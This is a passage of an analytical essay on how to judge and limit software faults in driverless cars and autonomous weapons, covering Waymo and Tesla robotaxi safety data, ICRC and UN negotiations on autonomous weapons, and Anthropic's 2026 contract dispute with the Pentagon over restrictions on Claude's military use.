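The evidence for Waymo doesn't apply to other companies' cars, because they run different software. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started removing that employee from some cars in January 2026. Its Model Y robotaxis kept their steering wheels and pedals, but the first Cybercabs, which Tesla put into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, have neither, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency.

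NHTSA opened an inquiry the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026), the inquiry covers about 1,000 cars, 45 of which were registered in Texas at the time. The regulator wants to know how Tesla certified the Cybercab and whether the company assumed that some federal standards did not apply to the car.

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet safety standards, and regulators check afterwards. A company whose design breaks the standards can ask for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained one in August 2026. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Tesla had not applied for one, and that its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the limit would not affect the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks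 the car does not comply under any reasonable reading of the rules.

The inquiry concerns the rules on controls and equipment, and a car could pass them all with a serious fault in its planning software. Speakers at the launch said the Cybercab is safer than a human driver. Outsiders need a crash count and a mileage figure to test this, but no national rule requires American companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Anyone who thinks a better record is enough has good grounds for letting Waymo's cars run unsupervised on city streets, but not yet for the Cybercab.

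### What an average can hide

Driverless cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. In Waymo's figures, crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another make up nearly half of its injury crashes, against about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo still had fewer of these rear-end injury crashes, 88 where human drivers would have had 169, so the larger share need not be alarming. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, explains that a type whose rate falls by more than the total shrinks as a share of crashes. By the same logic, rear-end crashes take up a larger share because they fell by less than the total.

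A new fault is harder to see in a fleet's overall record. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a software update doubles its rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. The fleet would have about five injury crashes that week instead of three. The extra crashes would raise the overall rate by about 1% if the fleet's record covered 271 million miles. Waymo pools data across software versions in this way because splitting the mileage would leave too few crashes in each group to compare.

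Some dangerous errors hardly affect injury figures. Waymo had to recall software that let its cars pass stopped school buses, an error that doesn't add to the injury count unless a car hits a child. According to Infobae, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures.

Waymo answers that it decides whether each new version of its software is ready by checking it against a list of criteria, and uses crash statistics only to confirm that decision after release. That is sensible, but if a company needs other evidence before it releases an update, a good past record isn't enough by itself.

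### Who bears the remaining risk

Fewer crashes overall could still leave some people worse off. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists at a 19% higher rate than human drivers did, but that result was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later, larger data set has 9 cyclist injury crashes, where 65 were expected. This makes it unlikely that the cars have shifted risk onto cyclists in general, though the figures come from the company.

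Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, so those crashes could injure fewer people. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference in injuries, because Waymo's cars also had far fewer crashes of every severity, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries someone, its injury rate rises from 0.67 per million miles driven to about 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64% below the benchmark for human driving. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, so counting only miles with a passenger would reduce Waymo's safety advantage over them by less.

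Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. That figure is too low, because at the company's own crash rates mileage would have to rise more than fivefold.

### The careful driver in law

"Better than human drivers" is an ambiguous standard because the human average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Suppose one driver in ten causes half of all crashes and everyone drives the same distance. The other nine then crash at only 56% of the average rate, so a car that was 20% safer than average would crash 44% more often than they do. A car that crashed 82% less often than average would still be much safer than those nine, but one only slightly safer than average could put careful people at greater risk. Teoh and colleagues similarly write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a driverless service "safe".

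British law sets the higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. So a car that matched a careful driver but caused new dangers elsewhere could still fall short. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government did not plan to have the full authorisation scheme running until the second half of 2027.

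The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has been preparing global rules that use a "competent and careful" human driver as their benchmark. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect six months or more after a vote, so manufacturers did not yet have to comply in early December 2026.

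A UN regulation on automated lane keeping shows how engineers can describe a careful driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, the regulation's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the model driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. Regulators can test this standard, but it covers only what a driver does once the danger has appeared.

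### The child in Santa Monica

A collision in California exposed that gap. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened inquiries.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car at 6 miles an hour has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14, so if the model is right, the software prevented a much worse injury.

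NHTSA asked instead whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand. Parents were dropping off their children, a crossing guard was on duty and parked cars blocked the view. Many careful drivers would have slowed down before they saw anyone run.

A rough calculation suggests that, given the software's fast reactions, a slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance increases with the square of the speed. The car slowed from 17 to 6 miles an hour before impact, which reduced the square of its speed by 253, from 289 to 36. At 15 miles an hour the square is only 225, so a car braking just as hard from the same spot would have stopped before it reached the child. The result is only indicative because Waymo's speeds are approximate and the child was moving.

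Someone who judges by the record would see this as one of 7 pedestrian injuries, by Waymo's count, where human drivers would have had about 93. That record strongly supports keeping the cars on the road, but it is a poor reason to leave the software unchanged, because a careful driver also has a duty to slow down near a school, and crash rates don't show whether the car met that duty.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to weapons

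The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not act out of fear or anger. His argument resembles the one for driverless cars, but nobody has comparable evidence for it. Teoh and colleagues could compare Waymo's 64 crashes with 900,509 crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving. No armed force publishes a similar count of its soldiers' attacks and how many hit the wrong people.

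Mistakes in war are also harder to count. A car crash leaves damage that police and insurers can inspect the same day. After an air strike, finding out whether the dead were civilians may require an investigation in enemy-held territory, and the force that carried out the strike has reasons not to look closely.

Even a weapon's good record could go out of date within weeks. An enemy that learns how a weapon picks its targets will disguise vehicles, jam signals and move among civilians, whereas pedestrians don't study a robotaxi's software to fool it. To argue that a weapon is good enough because it has a better record than soldiers, an armed force would first have to log its own soldiers' mistakes in each attack, then keep checking the weapon against them as the enemy adapted.

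## The view that place, time and number of actions must be limited

People who hold this view assume that engineers will never find every dangerous fault. They would let a machine run unsupervised only if it could do little harm before something stopped it. For example, a robotaxi would stay in a mapped district and pull over in thick fog. A weapon would search a small area for half an hour, strike at most once and then switch itself off.

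Limits on place, time and number of actions are meant to contain the harm from a software bug even when nobody knows about the bug in advance, much as a fuse protects a circuit whichever appliance goes wrong. But a limit sometimes stops a machine that was working properly. A weapon that shuts down after half an hour misses a target that arrives ten minutes later, and a robotaxi barred from driving in fog leaves its passengers waiting. People who agree that limits are needed can therefore disagree about how tight they should be.

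### How each limit reduces harm

An extended version of the earlier model shows what the limits do:

*expected harm per mission ≈ chance that something triggers the fault × number of harmful actions × harm per action*

A time limit lowers the chance of a trigger because the machine meets fewer situations. If the machine acts slowly, a time limit also reduces the number of harmful actions. A limit on area keeps the machine away from unfamiliar conditions, which are likely triggers, and if few people are in the area, each mistake hurts fewer people. A limit on target type makes harmful actions rarer, since fewer harmless objects resemble a warship than resemble a military truck. A limit on the number of engagements (separate attacks) directly caps the number of harmful actions.

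The faulty gun from the earlier example fires at a civilian car every 30 seconds, hits two people each time and carries 20 rounds. Suppose it runs unsupervised for ten hours, with a 1% chance each hour of triggering the fault. In the table below, the smaller area has a tenth as many people within reach of each shot. With the narrower target type, the gun mistakes a tenth as many cars for targets, so it fires every five minutes.

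| Limit | People hit if the fault is active from the start | Average number hit per mission |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten hours, 20 rounds) | 40 | 3.8 |
| One hour | 40 | 0.4 |
| Four rounds | 8 | 0.8 |
| Smaller area | 4 | 0.4 |
| Narrower target type | 40 | 3.5 |
| All four limits | 0.8 | 0.007 |

The time limit cuts the average by about 90% but leaves the worst case unchanged, because the gun can fire all its ammunition in ten minutes. Loading only four rounds cuts both figures by 80%. Narrowing the target type slows the gun but achieves little by itself, because the gun still has hours to fire every round. It would achieve more alongside the one-hour limit, because the gun could then fire only 12 times. Together, the four limits cut the average by a factor of more than 500.

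A time limit helps more against some faults than others. It would have worked well against the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, which grew with running time. But if a programmer stores the wrong radar signature in a loitering weapon, the fault is active from launch, and the first radar the weapon finds may be civilian. A limit on area or on the number of strikes protects better against that fault than a time limit.

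### Operational design domains

For vehicles, these limits make up the operational design domain, and robotaxi companies build them into the software. The route planner rejects destinations outside a mapped boundary, called a geofence. Weather can change during a trip, so the car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain and reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over.

Companies start driverless service within narrow limits and widen them later. In June 2022 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and never in heavy rain or fog. Streets are emptier at night, so a faulty car would meet fewer people. In August 2023 the commission allowed paid rides across the whole city at all hours.

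A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Another state regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles, asked the company to halve its fleet to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night during the investigation. This did not change the software, but it roughly halved the opportunities for a software fault to injure someone.

Regulators can also write the steps into their rules. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping at first covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice that meant motorway traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 kilometres an hour, at which a car has almost five times as much kinetic energy as it has at 60.

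Each expansion takes the cars into conditions their past record does not cover. Waymo began testing driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, with employees as passengers, and opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. The human benchmark in its safety figures excludes freeways, so the figures are not evidence of how its cars handle a stalled lorry at 65 miles an hour. An advocate of limits could accept Waymo's record on city streets and still want separate evidence for freeways.

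### Ship-defence guns

Navies already use weapons within limits of this kind. Phalanx, a short-range air-defence gun, is a ship's last protection against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is too little time for someone to approve each burst of fire. Crews therefore switch the gun to automatic mode when they expect an attack and switch it back afterwards.

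Phalanx's other limits come from its design. It searches for fast objects closing on the ship and can hit them only at short range. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds and it fires 4,500 a minute, so it can fire for about 21 seconds before it needs reloading. A fault could still do serious damage in that time, but only to something close to the ship.

In 2021, armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, adds that an operator can stop almost all of these weapons and that many are fixed in place.

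This practice is good evidence that armed forces can work within limits when stopping incoming missiles at sea, but weaker evidence that they can do so in land warfare, where civilians may be close to the targets. The ICRC warned in 2021 that militaries were interested in longer operations over larger areas, including cities, with less supervision.

### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC has called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its position paper proposes limiting the types of target and the duration, scale and geographic scope of an operation, and allowing armed forces to use the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC also wants effective human supervision and a way to deactivate each weapon in time or, where necessary, to make it destroy or disable itself. It proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those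 that target people, and applying these restrictions to the rest.

The ICRC's main argument for these limits is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing exactly what it will strike, when or where. This would be a problem even if the software were perfect. Bugs are another reason for the limits, and the ICRC warns that hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other systems make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

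The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. They can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small. A commander can check one empty valley before sending a weapon to search it for 20 minutes, but no commander can do the same for a whole province over three days.

This argument depends on when an attack legally begins, which lawyers dispute. If a weapon circles for six hours before it strikes, the attack might begin at activation or at the strike. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because that is the last time a person makes a judgment. On this reading, each extra hour of searching lengthens the time between the commander's judgment and the strike.

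The limit on target types follows from the same concern. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for UN talks in Geneva, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, current use or intended future use. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A weapon activated while the bus was carrying soldiers might strike it after its return to civilian service. A tank is much less likely to become civilian property before the weapon reaches it.

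The limit on situations would be the most restrictive in practice. Few towns are empty of civilians, even in wartime, so this limit would keep autonomous weapons out of most urban fighting. It would restrict an army that expects to fight in cities far more than a time limit would.

### The mine rule with numbers

States have already agreed on one set of numerical limits for weapons that act without an operator. The limits are in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. The protocol applies to landmines, which the ICRC describes as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

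The strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it stop working, typically a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

The second figure shows the value of a back-up. If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves, 1% of batteries fail to run down in time, and the faults are independent, only 0.1% of mines have both. If a single manufacturing defect caused both faults, more mines would stay live. The protocol covers this case by limiting the combined failure rate of the two mechanisms, so a manufacturer can't show that it meets the limit by testing each one separately.

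The protocol also lets armies choose between a limit on time and a limit on place. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must either meet the same standards or lie inside a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate for them.

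Many governments thought the time limits were too weak. A mine set to destroy itself on day 30 can still kill a child on day 2. In 1997 these governments agreed a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines for the states that join it. The protocol shows that states can agree on numerical limits for a narrow class of weapon, but those limits don't necessarily make the weapon acceptable.

### The UN negotiating text of December 2025

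A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), working under the same convention, drafted "elements" for a possible international instrument from 2024 to 2026. The group's previous report had already included limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

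According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), one way for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is to restrict an operation's types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. These limits are meant to allow the people responsible for the weapon to anticipate and control its effects.

One other measure in the text would keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and restrict it to military objects. A second is timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism with which the weapon destroys or disables itself. A weapon that has lost its radio link could satisfy this measure with a timer, much as scattered mines do.

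The wording is weaker than the mine protocol's. States "should" take these measures, whereas the protocol's requirements bind the states that have joined it. The text does flatly prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. A state could breach that prohibition by letting a weapon search too widely for too long, but the text sets no limit in hours, kilometres or engagements.

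### The report of 4 September 2026

The draft still limited duration, area and number of engagements when the final week of talks began. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, urged delegates to keep "operational restrictions" on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. The draft no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC was asking for it to be restored.

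On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had split one measure in two because some delegations thought only its opening mattered, and had kept the rest because many others considered it essential. This was probably the measure on limits, which in December began with the duty to anticipate and control effects and then listed limits as a way to fulfil it.

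Delegates adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, though they finished in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the last round of bargaining removed, including references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The limits on time, space and engagements are not on that list, so they probably survived.

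For software faults, the loss of the reference to reliability matters most. The ICRC had wanted to keep a requirement that weapons identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. Limits reduce the harm an unreliable weapon can do, but a weapon could stay within every limit on time and area and still often misidentify its targets. The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks would still apply to such a weapon, but the ban specifies no failure rate for engineers to design for.

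Delegates also disagreed about which weapons the report should cover. The draft had an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". According to a transcript of United Nations talks from the same week, Ireland objected that an operator's assessment of those targets becomes less accurate the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Suppose an operator launches a weapon at a military convoy. If the weapon arrives two minutes later, the convoy is probably still there, but after five hours refugees could be using the same road.

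According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said before the report's adoption that the group understood the phrase to mean a group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception would not apply if the system chose its own targets within a broader category. However, the chair did not mention a time after which the operator's choice would expire.

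Some governments accepted the report because it left them much freedom. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters article, describes the text as non-binding and notes that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment. Türkiye put on record that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control. According to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a later preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

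### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The experts' report went to a review conference of the convention's 128 member states in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted the states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. They agreed instead that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

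Under the mandate, the experts will recommend what legal form the result should take, and a binding protocol is one possibility, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

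States also have to decide which weapons to ban and which to restrict, and whether the restrictions will include numerical limits. Strict limits are hard to achieve because the convention decides by consensus, so one determined objector can block an agreement. By September, 70 member states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, which Human Rights Watch points out is a majority. But Russia sees no need for additional restrictions, and Türkiye has said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

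Even a successful outcome would not take effect for years. Amended Protocol II came into force more than two and a half years after its adoption, and it binds only the states that have accepted it. Until then, armed forces must obey the existing law of armed conflict, which requires them to limit the effects of their attacks but sets no maximum running time for an autonomous weapon.

### Limits without numbers

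The most serious objection to this approach is that limits with no set numbers may restrict very little. An army could let a weapon search an entire province for three days and truthfully say that it had limited the area and the duration. Engineers would have no fixed figure to build into the software, and investigators would struggle to show that a commander had exceeded the limit.

Supporters of flexible limits reply that no single figure would be safe everywhere. A weapon with a search radius of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres. In open ocean, that area might contain a few ships, all of which a navy could identify beforehand. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would contain about 1.6 million people, and even a 1-kilometre radius would contain nearly 16,000. A maximum strict enough for the city would make many weapons useless at sea.

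The right time limit also depends on the task. American scatterable mines have had self-destruct settings ranging from four hours to 15 days, because an army may want to block a road for an afternoon or protect a position for two weeks. The US Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires the time and area of an engagement to match the intentions of commanders and operators.

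The reply is a convincing argument against one universal number, but it doesn't justify having no numbers. Amended Protocol II has precise figures because they apply to a narrow class of mine. The UN's lane-keeping regulation could set a maximum of 60 kilometres an hour because it covered one function on one kind of road. States could likewise set separate figures for each type of autonomous weapon, such as guns that defend ships and loitering weapons that hunt radars.

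Robotaxis also show that limits can vary with context and still be specific. No law sets one service area for every robotaxi, but Cruise's first permit in San Francisco named the hours and the maximum speed, and a regulator outside the company could enforce them. During a war, nobody outside an army can enforce such limits on its weapons. States could still require commanders, before activating a weapon, to record the area, duration, target types and maximum number of engagements, and to keep this record with the weapon's log. Investigators could then check whether the weapon had stayed within its limits and whether those limits had been reasonable for that place.

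## The view that a person must stay in charge of dangerous decisions

An autonomous machine makes its own decisions even within strict limits on place, time and number of actions. Some critics want a person to always be able to interrupt the machine before it repeats a mistake. Others go further and say that people must never leave certain acts to a machine, above all an attack on a human being, however well the machine works.

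The demand that a person be able to interrupt the system applies to cars as well as weapons. The stricter demand applies almost entirely to weapons, because cars are not designed to hit people.

### A person as a fail-safe

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that a person can serve as a weapon's fail-safe, keeping the damage small once something else has gone wrong. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly in most conditions and asks what happens when it doesn't, without claiming that people choose targets better than machines.

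He argues that any complex weapon will eventually pick a wrong target, because nobody can test every combination of software and surroundings. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person's approval for each attack. Once that person learns of a mistake, they can withhold the next approval, so the damage may end with one wrong attack. An autonomous weapon can repeat the error on one target after another until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Even if both weapons make their first mistake equally often, the autonomous one can do much more damage each time it fails.

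Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. All four could use the same software to recognise a target.

| Weapon | Who approves the target | Time in the air | Wrong radars it can hit before a person must act again |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy loitering weapon | Nobody; a person chooses only the area | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
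| Semi-autonomous drone | A person, before each shot | Many hours | 1 |
| Fully autonomous drone | Nobody | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

If a fault made the software mistake airport radars for military ones, a HARM missile could hit an airport only if there was one in the small area its sensor covers during its short flight. A Harpy drone has hours to find an airport, but it can strike only once. A semi-autonomous drone could send its operator a picture, and the operator might recognise the airport. A fully autonomous drone with six missiles could hit six airports before anyone noticed the error.

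The Harpy shows that limiting the number of attacks can partly substitute for human control. An advocate of limits could give the autonomous drone only one missile, but identical machines share the same faults, so 50 single-shot weapons in the air could make 50 wrong attacks. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He wants armed forces to add up the damage that all their weapons of one type could do at the same time.

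A drone that can return to base creates another danger. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because nobody can recover it afterwards, but a commander might send a reusable drone to patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun. If that drone then destroyed an enemy radar, it might start a war that no government had chosen, even though its software had identified the target correctly.

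### The runaway gun

A "runaway" machine gun is a simpler version of this problem. A worn part or an overheated barrel can keep the gun firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner keeps the gun pointed in a safe direction and either breaks the ammunition belt or lets it run out. This is dangerous, but the gunner notices at once and still controls where the bullets go.

A faulty autonomous weapon is like a runaway gun that also aims itself. Its operator may be many kilometres away and unaware of the fault, and cannot keep it pointed at empty ground. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, Scharre's 2015 article in Defense One, notes that the operators of the Patriot system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could physically reach and disable it. To disable a distant drone, its operator would need a working radio link and software that still responded to commands.

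Comparing a faulty autonomous weapon to a runaway gun overstates the danger of some weapons. A runaway gun keeps firing no matter what is in front of it, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon fires only when something matches its mistaken description of a target, so over empty sea it might never fire. The comparison fits best when the weapon has plenty of ammunition and is near many objects it could mistake for targets.

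### What counts as control

A person who approves an attack every few seconds, without time to look at the targets, is in the loop but controls very little. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude this kind of approval. The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition, and the UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The ICRC still used the older phrase on 18 November 2026, when it urged states to preserve such control over the use of force.

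Scharre separates the safety question, which he calls effective control, from the legal and moral one. To have effective control, an operator must be able to predict what the system will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does. He gives the example of a driverless car with a steering wheel and brake. At motorway speed in dense traffic, an inattentive person has only the illusion of control. If the car is moving slowly, an attentive person might not prevent the first collision but could stop the car from hitting more people.

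Meaningful control requires more than effective control. The person must know enough about the target to judge whether the attack is right, have time to think, be free to refuse and be answerable for the result. Someone who could switch off a weapon at any moment but knew nothing about the people it was attacking would have only effective control.

Companies that run driverless robotaxis have a looser kind of control, because nobody can prevent a particular crash but the company can take the fleet off the road after one. A single robotaxi error usually hurts few people, so this may be enough for someone who mainly worries about repeated errors. Withdrawing a weapon after its first error would not be enough if that error could destroy a block of flats.

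### The two proposed bans

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty with two prohibitions.

One proposed ban would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, such as a weapon that keeps learning after launch and changes what it treats as a target. Stop Killer Robots' version would ban weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control. The UN text of December 2025 already contains a similar prohibition, so governments have partly accepted this idea.

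In a working paper for the UN session that began on 31 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It proposed this as an addition to the draft, so governments had not yet accepted it. The word "used" would extend the ban to a drone designed to attack vehicles if an army set it to target people.

This ban would rule out a sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who crosses a line, but not a ship's gun that fires at missiles. It would also allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank, even though the attack would kill the crew. A tank remains a military object from one hour to the next, but soldiers gain legal protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A sensor that detects a body and a rifle may not detect surrender.

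### What better engineering could and could not answer

Some arguments for human control depend on machines being unreliable. Machines misread scenes, repeat errors and meet conditions nobody tested. These arguments get weaker as the machines improve, and anyone who relies on them alone should accept autonomous weapons once the weapons are reliable enough.

According to the argument from dignity, killing is so grave that a human being must make the decision, someone who understands what a death means and can choose to show mercy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made this case to the Human Rights Council in 2013. On this view, even a machine that made no targeting errors would wrong the people it killed, because it would treat them as patterns in sensor data.

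Critics point out that an artillery shell can't consider its victims either, and that gunners seldom see whom they hit. Supporters can answer that the gunners at least chose a specific place and moment to strike. But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon also chooses the area and period in which it operates, so the difference is partly one of degree. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing against a weapon that searches a city for hours than against one that attacks a single trench within a minute.

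A related argument is that autonomous weapons shift decisions about force from soldiers, whose profession trains them to make such decisions, to programmers. According to Defense One, the soldier who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for putting it into operation, but its engineers and programmers are responsible for how it selects targets. If the weapon did something unexpected, the soldier could sometimes fairly say that they had not intended it. A law could make the commander answer for everything the weapon did, which would settle whom to punish, but programmers would still have made the decisions about force. Better engineering would make unexpected attacks rarer, but it would not change who had made those decisions.

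These differences affect what a treaty should contain. A rule based on unreliability could let a weapon into service once it passed a demanding test, but no test result would satisfy a rule based on dignity.

### Anthropic's refusal

Some of these arguments became the subject of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude. Claude is a large language model, a general-purpose program that learns from huge amounts of text. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company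 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal publicly on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the leading AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the guardrails such weapons needed did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. In an earlier email, he had told officials that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

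Amodei objects mainly that the models are unreliable. Unlike the ICRC, he did not ask for a permanent ban on weapons that target people, and his objection could lapse if the models and guardrails became good enough. He was also describing general-purpose AI as of February 2026. A Harpy matches radio signals against stored signatures, so Claude's weaknesses are little evidence of how often a Harpy fails. The statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the models fell short.

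### The Pentagon's reply

In reply, officials mostly argued about who should decide. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told Amodei in person that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later Hegseth wrote on social media that the military must have unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. He accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

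Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law required, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that its leaders had stated at a December meeting that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would have good reason to object to having to call a supplier during a battle.

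Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides largely agreed about what the military should do for the time being. They disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the military to it by contract.

A contract would have given Anthropic a legal right to object if the Pentagon changed its mind, but in practice it was a weak safeguard because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies, and OpenAI announced a deal with it around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed.

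### The blacklisting and the courts

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would make the designation. He signed it on 3 March.

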